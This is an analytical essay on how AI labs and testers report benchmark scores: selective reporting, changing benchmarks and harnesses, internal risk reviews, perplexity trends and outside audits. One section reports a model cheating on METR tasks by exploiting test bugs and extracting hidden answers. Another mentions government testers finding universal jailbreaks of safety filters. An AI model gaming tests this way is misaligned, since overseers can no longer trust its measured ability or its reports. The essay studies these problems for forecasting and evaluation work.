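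The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The first requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires only about 27. LMArena objected that the 100-point figure depended entirely on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which is much closer to what the measured noise implies and would raise a model's win rate from 50% to less than 52%.

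LMArena's strongest argument is that the bias shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model, because the developer didn't use those votes to choose it. If a developer picks a model after 2,000 votes and the site then adds 2,000 new ones, the votes used to pick it make up only half of the total, and the inflation halves. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

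That remedy isn't available for an internal-only model because nobody outside the lab can add fresh results. Any luck in the published score stays there until release. The modest inflation on Chatbot Arena is therefore a poor guide to the inflation in a lab's own announcements, which could be smaller or larger depending on the test and the number of attempts.

LMArena also disputed the claim of favouritism. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model, and The Decoder quotes the team calling it "a positive thing" if this helps models match people's preferences. That argument is sound for a developer choosing what to release, but it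 doesn't help readers judge how good the chosen model is, because the same votes helped to choose it.

In an earlier reply, the operators said their policy stopped developers from reporting just their highest test score, because the site published only the score of the model released to the public. The developer and blogger Simon Willison answered that this missed the main point, because a company could still submit dozens of models, release whichever scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished. Readers would then lose useful information about how good the company's models usually are, he said.

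Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues increased their own submissions from one version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena noted that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different. Still, a lab that can practise on a test before publishing its score can improve that score by more than luck alone would.

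Meta's Llama 4 also shows how the choice of checkpoint can distort results. In April 2025 its model Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users because they found it worse than lower-ranked models. The article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* relays a likely explanation. Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality", so the score was correct but belonged to a model that readers couldn't use.

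Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a few private versions at once, for instance three. If the same rule applied to internal tests, a lab would have to state how many checkpoints it had tested and give all their scores, so readers could estimate the inflation themselves.

### How rarely two parties report the same test

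A measurement by a second party would expose much of this selective reporting, but most published scores don't have one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Many of those pairs presumably involve obscure models or tests, so the share should be lower for well-known models on well-known benchmarks.

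Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Readers can't tell from this whose scores were too high, because differences in harness and settings can raise or lower a score, and they can rarely find out which settings a developer used. In the whole collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model, the developers reported none of those details and the outside groups reported 16.6%.

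### Automated research in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Chatbot Arena rewards high scores, but Anthropic's Risk Reports create the opposite incentive because the company uses them to argue that its models pose little risk. In both of its reviews of the reports' sections on automated research, METR found signs that Anthropic had understated what its AI could do.

Anthropic's main evidence for the February 2026 report was a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The company's older tests could no longer rule anything out, because the model had reached the top score on most of them. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised several aspects of the survey's design.

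The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as fifteen who thought it was 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting staff write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR found that one of them had never answered the question directly, and said counting this person as a "no" was inaccurate. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the system card for Opus 4.6.

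Checking only the high answers biases the result even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose one in five answers was a mistake, among high and low answers alike. A follow-up on the five high answers would find about one mistake and leave four. About two of the 11 people who gave low answers should have answered high, but nobody followed up with them. Checking every answer would therefore have found about six high answers instead of four. METR rated this as a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed staff to change their answers, although it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

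METR thought the survey's wording might also have anchored staff to answers that understated the model's abilities. The survey was presented as a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and its key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. A biased survey can still reach the right answer, but outsiders could not have confirmed it this way if Anthropic had kept the model internal.

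The dispute in August was about a single number. Anthropic told the public "not yet by a factor of 2", but in its private version it called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

The exact size of the speedup from AI matters because Anthropic has tied commitments to it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. This gives Anthropic a reason to prefer saying it hasn't reached that point, since saying it has would mean admitting that costly measures are due.

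News coverage repeated the public wording without the private doubts. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic's research was significantly faster with AI, but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. A reader who took that to mean 1.5 times as fast would have expected Anthropic's AECI scores to rise by about 22 points a year, up from 15. At 1.97 times, they would rise by nearly 30, so after a year the forecast would be about seven points too low, or nearly three months of progress at the faster pace.

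Anthropic's wording is defensible because it matched the company's best guess. Brinsa reports that the company suspected even its private figure of almost two was an overestimate. But the public version left out the uncertainty, which is most of what readers need to know when an estimate is near a threshold.

### Reasons to understate other abilities

Labs have similar reasons to be cautious about what they publish on cybersecurity and biology. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge can oblige a lab to add safeguards that drive customers away. In the statement that thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters for biological risk block many harmless requests, that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own more permissive models. He offered this as proof that Anthropic accepts losses for safety. It also means that a lab would make more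 money if it concluded that its model was safe enough for weaker filters.

A lab can get a low result without falsifying anything by giving the model little time, a basic harness or few attempts, and then truthfully reporting that it failed. It can also publish an average where the highest score would be more relevant. If a model completes a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, an attacker who can try 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A published success rate of 5% would be correct but would make the model seem much safer than it is.

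For these tests, reporting the best of several runs can therefore be the honest choice, although it inflates the estimate of typical performance. The average is the right figure for predicting an ordinary test score, but the best result over many attempts is a better guide to whether an attack will happen.

The published evidence of understated results concerns automated research. No lab is known to have similarly lowered its cybersecurity or biology results to avoid obligations. Marcus accused Anthropic of the opposite, making Mythos Preview's hacking ability look more impressive than it was. A reputation for dangerously capable AI can attract investors and government customers, so it is hard to guess whether a lab's results are too high or too low without looking at the conditions of each test.

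Labs sometimes publish bad news about themselves too. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a cybersecurity blogger, noted that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also worsened an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are automatic filters for dangerous content. These disclosures show that Anthropic doesn't publish only flattering results, but they don't show how much it leaves out.

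Labs also hold back good results that could help competitors. A lab that publishes a gain in training speed loses part of its advantage, even if it doesn't describe the method, because rivals learn that the gain is possible and worth pursuing. These omissions make published progress look slower than it is, especially on the measures that matter most to forecasters, such as growth in training efficiency. Launch announcements have the opposite bias, but forecasters who use both kinds of document can't assume that the errors cancel, because the announcements inflate benchmark scores while the omissions hide a rate of progress.

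### The labs' defence of redaction

McCandlish said the November redactions were meant to protect commercial secrets and avoid speeding up other labs. That would be an innocent explanation if Anthropic redacted by type of information, regardless of the results. A company that always removes training methods and efficiency figures, whether they are impressive or disappointing, hides a lot without biasing what is left.

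Some evidence supports that reading. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, and METR published one that contradicted the tone of the company's August report. In the spring, Anthropic had more power over the outcome. METR wrote that the terms of the February review allowed the company to veto publication altogether, but Anthropic let it publish a critical review with no redactions. Anthropic had also agreed that METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared.

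Outsiders can't check Anthropic's redaction rule, because Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive after seeing the findings. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Because METR could flag the redactions that mattered, readers at least know that evidence is missing and what a reviewer who saw it concluded.

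The defence would be stronger if a lab named the categories it would redact before a review began, and kept to them whatever the results. It could also publish figures late, since a measure of training efficiency loses most of its commercial value once competitors have caught up. These steps would make it much harder for a lab to hide a result because it was unwelcome, without revealing current methods.

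## How changing benchmarks and test conditions break comparisons

A lab that followed a fixed rule about what to publish could still give forecasters the wrong trend, because two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, run the same way. Results that share a label can differ in their problems, their harness, their scoring rule or the model itself. Naam's case against the Mythos Preview jump and the case for starting from internal models both depend on these differences being small, which they often aren't.

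### FrontierMath's changing problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved about 25% of them. No other model had passed 2% at the time. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the newly released version of o3 and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several reasons why its result differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or given the model more computing power to reason with. OpenAI had also used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

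The change of problems can't explain all of o3's drop from 25% to 10%. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set consisted of the same 180 problems plus 110 new ones, and o3 solved the same 45 and none of the additions, it would still have scored 15.5%. At least a third of the drop must therefore have another cause, and probably much more, because o3 is unlikely to have failed every new problem. Luck is a poor explanation too, as the standard error of a 10% score on 290 problems is under two points. OpenAI never released the December version, so outsiders can't rerun it on FrontierMath to measure how much of the remaining drop came from the harness, the computing power or the model.

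In June 2026 Epoch AI changed FrontierMath again, releasing a corrected version of Tier 4, its hardest part, with 43 problems instead of 50. The wider update dealt with errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

Errors in an answer key lower strong models' scores the most. If every error made the grader reject a correct answer, and the errors fell evenly across easy and hard problems, a model able to solve 90% of the problems would have scored about 52% on the uncorrected set, while a model able to solve 10% would have scored about 6%. Correcting the key would then raise the strong model's score by about 38 points and the weak model's by about four. The real effect was presumably smaller, because some errors would not have changed a grade.

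The correction explains little of the progress on Tier 4. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Even on the worst-case assumption above, the 2025 model's corrected score would have been only about 9%. But if the original problems had stayed in use, a 2025 forecasting question asking when an AI would pass 80% on Tier 4 might have been impossible to resolve yes, no matter how good the models became.

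Indexes also change their contents, sometimes within days of a launch. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra at 61 on the Intelligence Index on 3 September, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Four days later the firm moved the index to version 4.3, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53. By late November, OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra used version 5.0.1. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported the leading models tied at 62, provided that Fable 5.2 ran below its maximum setting. A reader who compared Astra's 61 in September with the leading models' 62 in November would conclude that progress had almost stopped, though the index had changed at least twice in between.

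Eight of the nine benchmarks Mowshowitz names from those launch charts have version numbers. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in April, and OpenAI tested Astra on version 4.0 in September.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for it. Astra got 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which includes context-management features that OpenAI designed. Context management means keeping some earlier moves in view and shortening or dropping others, which is necessary because a long game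 produces more text than a model can use well at once.

OpenAI cited the higher figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and described the benchmark as saturated. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. If meeting the baseline earns full marks for a level, that figure must come from the 99.9% run, because full marks on 96% of levels would give an overall score of at least 96%. The article presents the result as independent confirmation of a real jump, which is fair because the foundation ran the test itself, but it leaves out the score that was 37 points lower.

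Someone comparing Astra with a rival should use 62.7% and the rival's score in the same harness. The 99.9% figure may be more useful to someone asking what OpenAI's customers can do with the model, if the product they buy has the same features as the one tested. A forecast question with an 80% threshold would resolve yes under one harness and no under the other for the same model.

A harness can also reverse the order of two models. In one of the tests in the Mythos Preview card, a model has to make a piece of heavily used numerical code run faster. Anthropic reports these best speedups:

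| Model | Harness | Best speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | standard | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | experimental | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | standard | 399× |

Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell below the eight-hour level in the standard harness but exceeded the 40-hour level in an experimental one. In the standard harness, Mythos Preview looks twice as good as Opus 4.6, but its result there was lower than Opus 4.6's in the experimental harness. These are best results, so chance may account for some of the differences. Anthropic also found a bug in the same suite that limited models to 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), even if they could handle a million. It then reran Opus 4.6.

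Some rankings deliberately test the model and its harness together. For its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis ran each model in its maker's own software. Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex, about the same as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Fable 5.1 led with 70 in Claude Code. The scores are a reasonable guide to which product to buy, but they can't show how much of the three-point lead over Astra comes from Fable 5.1 and how much from Claude Code.

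### Three ways to score a cheat

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its usual harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test or by using a strategy that the task forbids. On some tasks the model packed code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons, depending on how it treated these attempts:

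| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

A simplified example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which it solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours, but both are based on only six attempts. METR also lost data this way, because discarding the cheating attempts left no results for several of its most informative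 long tasks.

Going from 11.3 hours to 270 is a 24-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that equals 32 months of progress, and even at one every four months it equals 18.

Counting cheating as failure is the best guide to usefulness, because a person who wants the work done gains nothing from a model that steals the answer. But it may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass the test by any means, which forecast questions are rarely about.

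METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions. METR also believes the prompts in its harness and the wording of its tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could get a different cheating rate from the same model.

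The choice of rule for scoring cheating mostly affects the newest part of the trend. A model that rarely cheats gets about the same time horizon under any of the rules, so older points on METR's chart should stay roughly where they are while the latest ones move by a factor of 20 or more.

### Different models under one name

Apart from its FrontierMath results, o3 changed between announcement and release. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation measured an early version at 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles. The o3 released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium reasoning setting, and the foundation reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was a different model, tuned for use in products. A forecaster who recorded the release of o3 as the date customers got a model scoring 75% would have been wrong.

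The name Claude Mythos Preview also covers several versions. Besides the final checkpoint and the early one that outside testers had, Anthropic used a "helpful only" version without safeguards for some tests of dangerous abilities. The examples of failures in the card come from various checkpoints, which Anthropic believes are broadly representative.

Adding or removing safeguards can change a result even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will attack targets it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous about whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra had them, some of its improvement over Sol could come from the safeguards rather than the model.

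### Linking two versions of a test

When a benchmark changes, forecasters can sometimes compare old and new scores using a model that someone has scored on both versions. They could shift other models' scores by the same number of points, but this can produce impossible results. For example, if the linking model gets 40% on the old version and 50% on the new one, subtracting ten points turns another model's 70% on the new version into an estimated 60% on the old one, but it turns 5% into minus 5%.

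Log-odds avoid the problem. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. In the formula behind the ECI, a model's log-odds on a benchmark equal α(C − D), the slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If both sets have the same slope:

log-odds on old set − log-odds on new set = α(difficulty of new set − difficulty of old set)

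The model's capability has cancelled out, so the difference should be the same for every model. The linking model supplies it:

1. Its log-odds are ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41 on the old set and ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 on the new one, a difference of −0.41.
2. The other model's log-odds on the new set are ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.
3. On the old set they should be 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44.
4. That corresponds to a score of 1 / (1 + e^−0.44), or about 61%.

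The two methods agree in the middle of the scale and disagree near its ends:

| Score on new set | Old set, by log-odds | Old set, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | −5% |
| 30% | 22% | 20% |
| 70% | 61% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% |
| 98% | 97% | 88% |

The most fragile assumption behind the 61% estimate is that both sets have the same slope, meaning that scores rise equally sharply with ability. If the old set's slope were 0.08 and the new set's 0.21, the estimate would fall to 48%, and if the slopes were swapped, it would rise to 86%. A forecaster can't detect a difference in slope with one linking model, but with two of different ability, they can estimate the ratio of the slopes as well as the shift.

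Both sets also have to test the same skill. If the new problems involve more geometry, a model that is unusually good at geometry will get too high an estimated score on the old set. The linking model must be the same version, run in the same harness and scored by the same rule both times, and it must not have trained on either set. If it had trained on some of the old problems, its old score would be too high, the new set would look harder than it is, and the estimate for every other model would be too high.

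If each set has 100 problems, noise in the linking model's two scores alone gives the 61% estimate a 95% range of about 47% to 73%. Using three linking models with independent errors would narrow that range to between 53% and 68%.

When only the answer key has changed, a test's owner, such as Epoch AI, could do better by regrading older models' stored answers against the corrected key, which requires no assumption about slopes. Outsiders can link two versions of a test only through models they can run, so an internal-only model can have a score on one version but can't serve as the link unless the lab publishes its scores on both. Outsiders also lose links when companies withdraw old models.

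### Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's

Anthropic's AECI links the company's internal data to Epoch AI's through only a few results. An error in those results would shift Anthropic's models up or down relative to everyone else's. Having so few results therefore weakens the claim that Mythos Preview led its rivals on the index more than it weakens the claim that Anthropic's own progress had sped up.

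The mix of benchmarks affects both claims. Suppose a new model gains ten points in coding and two in mathematics. An index that is three-quarters coding and one-quarter mathematics would rise by about eight points, or about six months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace of 15 points a year. With the weights reversed, it would rise by four points, or about three months. A real index isn't a simple average, but it responds in the same direction. If the AECI leans towards coding, as Todd suspects, Mythos Preview could be well above trend on it and close to trend on Epoch AI's index without either organisation having made a mistake.

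Anthropic checked its result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found that the ratio of the new slope to the old one stayed relatively stable. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. It still named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, writing that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths.

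The index's error bars don't fully cover that uncertainty. Anthropic computed them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, which shows how much the score depends on individual benchmarks. But every refit draws on the same collection, so if the collection favours coding, the refits do too, and the error bars stay narrow.

### When a lab's own tests saturate

Most of the AECI's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and near the top of a benchmark a tiny change in score corresponds to a large change in ability. Going from 98% to 99%, which would take one more correct answer on a 100-problem test, raises the log-odds from 3.89 to 4.60. With a slope of 0.1, that increase equals seven ECI points, or half a year of apparent progress at the public pace of 14 points a year.

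A saturated test can make a new model look no better than the last one. Anthropic stopped reporting the research tasks that have a maximum score because they no longer separated recent models, but it kept those without one, such as the speedup tasks, for comparison. When a lab says a model "saturates" a test, as OpenAI wrote of Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, it is claiming that the model has at least a certain level of ability. The score can't show how far above that level the model is, and the test can't measure the next model's improvement.

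Saturation does the most damage to claims about safety, because a suite like Anthropic's research tasks can support such a claim only when a model fails. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability being tested, and that 95% of models with the ability pass but only 10% of models without it do. A failure would cut the reviewer's estimate to about 1%. Now suppose that models have improved until 90% of those without the ability also pass. A pass would then raise the estimate only from 20% to 21%. Anthropic accepted that a pass on its suite was weak evidence and did not use the suite in its decision.

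Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview wasn't close to substituting for its researchers. It described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of its scaling policy, based on conversations with staff and observation of their work. Anthropic conceded that the grounds for this judgment are hard to show to outsiders, especially when the model does so well on formal tests.

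It offered a few examples of the model's failures instead. In one, a user had to catch four factual errors in the model's tutorial about computer chips. In another, the model had finished speeding up a program but went on to run about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky timing, and recorded an outlier as its new best. These examples show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but a forecaster can't plot them on a chart or use them to tell whether the next model makes such mistakes half as often.

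### Perplexity as a fixed yardstick

OpenAI has proposed measuring models by how well they predict a fixed body of text, which avoids harnesses, answer keys and cheating. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed results for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that the industry should use the same kind of measure to set common limits on development.

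The measure applies to a base model, which is what a lab has after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in the test text gives:

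log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 90% and 10%, its log-perplexity on them would be (0.69 + 0.11 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.03. Lower is better, and zero means perfect prediction. Raising e to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

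These are the values that OpenAI gave in the text of the essay, some of them by way of reports in the Hindustan Times and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
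| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent upgrade | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The text doesn't change, so new problems can't distort comparisons, and there is nothing for a model to cheat on. OpenAI also plotted an unreleased internal model on the same chart, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare an internal model with its public predecessors on one scale.

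METR fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. METR left the internal model out of the fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in a footnote mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to AI doing the research.

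Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one. The earlier rate is a crude summary. It adds up to a fall of about 0.07 over the three and a quarter years before the break, which is less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Most of the period after GPT-4 was therefore close to flat.

The best argument against relying on perplexity alone is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's models improved enormously in between through reasoning and other training after pretraining, and a forecaster who followed only log-perplexity would have missed nearly all of that improvement. OpenAI lists this among the measure's limits, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can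 do without reducing its perplexity.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's apparent acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is small. OpenAI tests all its models on the same text, so luck in the choice of text should largely cancel out when it compares them, unless newer models happen to suit that text better.

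OpenAI's newer training data may well suit the test text better, because that text is code. If OpenAI has increased the share of code in its training data, its models' log-perplexity on code would improve faster than their general ability to predict text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix among the things labs adjust in pretraining. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark covering many kinds of text, because they did not think perplexity on one kind should stand in for the others. A second series of log-perplexity results, on ordinary prose, would largely answer Ord's worry.

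Mowshowitz also raises the issue of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and he isn't sure that the chart corrects for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 225. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90, and if it cuts the file into 225, the log-perplexity is 1.00. That difference is bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the model's predictions are identical in both cases.

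The 2024 tokenizer switch can't have caused a fall in 2026, but it might have hidden earlier progress. A newer tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for that, models from GPT-4o onwards look worse than they were, the earlier trend looks too flat, and the ratio of seven is too high. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the problem.

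Differences in tokenizers and training data also make it harder to compare labs. OpenAI lists this difficulty first among its caveats, according to Mint's *Explained*, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider the labs' scores directly comparable. No other lab has published an equivalent series.

Log-perplexity is also far from anything a forecast question is likely to ask about. OpenAI concedes that it corresponds to no task, and Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS note that a low score doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. A forecaster can therefore estimate with some confidence when an OpenAI model will reach 0.70 but still have little idea what it will be able to do.

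Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.60, a model at 0.80 would have 0.20 of avoidable loss left, and a model at 0.70 would have 0.10. A fall of 0.04 for the first model and 0.02 for the second would each remove a fifth of the avoidable loss. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and expects smaller falls to represent larger gains in ability, so a flatter curve in the future might not mean that AI progress has slowed.

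Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and the other labs to publish their own series of results even if the industry hasn't agreed on a shared text. He cares most about how results change from one model to the next within a single family, which a lab could show using its own fixed text.

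## What outside reviewers and regulators can check

Outsiders can't recompute OpenAI's perplexity figures, because the test text is the company's private code. They can still learn something about unreleased models when a lab gives a tester early access, lets a reviewer read its internal data, or publishes work that anyone can check, such as a mathematical proof. In most of these cases, the lab decides which model outsiders see.

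### Four kinds of check

The table ranks the checks by how much of a claim about a model's performance each one can confirm.

| Check | What it can confirm | Who chooses the model version | Who can edit the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a released model | The score, how often the model fails, and how much the harness matters | The tester, from the versions on sale | Only the tester |
| Test of a pre-release checkpoint | A score for one version on one date | The lab | The tester, sometimes after the lab has read a draft |
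| Review of a lab's private data | Whether the lab's own figures support its claims | The lab, though the reviewer can ask for more | The reviewer, subject to the lab's redactions |
| Output that anyone can verify | One success | The lab | Nobody, but the lab decides which outputs to publish |

Rerunning a test ranks first among the checks because anyone who doubts the result can run the test again. Independent reruns are easiest with models that people can download. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023 and labels three of them "No company involvement". All three cover DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models with downloadable versions. METR worked with the developer on the other 19.

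Tests of pre-release checkpoints don't always give the public early information about the released model. The ARC Prize Foundation's December 2024 score for o3 came from a version that customers never got. METR dates its o3 evaluation 16 April 2025, the day of the release. Neither test gave forecasters an early check on the version that was released.

Governments also get some early access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their filters for dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers found ways around the filters, including "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. Such tests can prove that a safeguard fails, but the testers saw only the versions the companies gave them.

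A review of private data can cover things that no single test can, such as how fast a company's models are improving. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the main example. Readers can't repeat the analysis, so its value to them depends on the terms under which the reviewer worked.

### METR's terms

METR had no right to disclose its findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements and says the pilots should not be considered audits.

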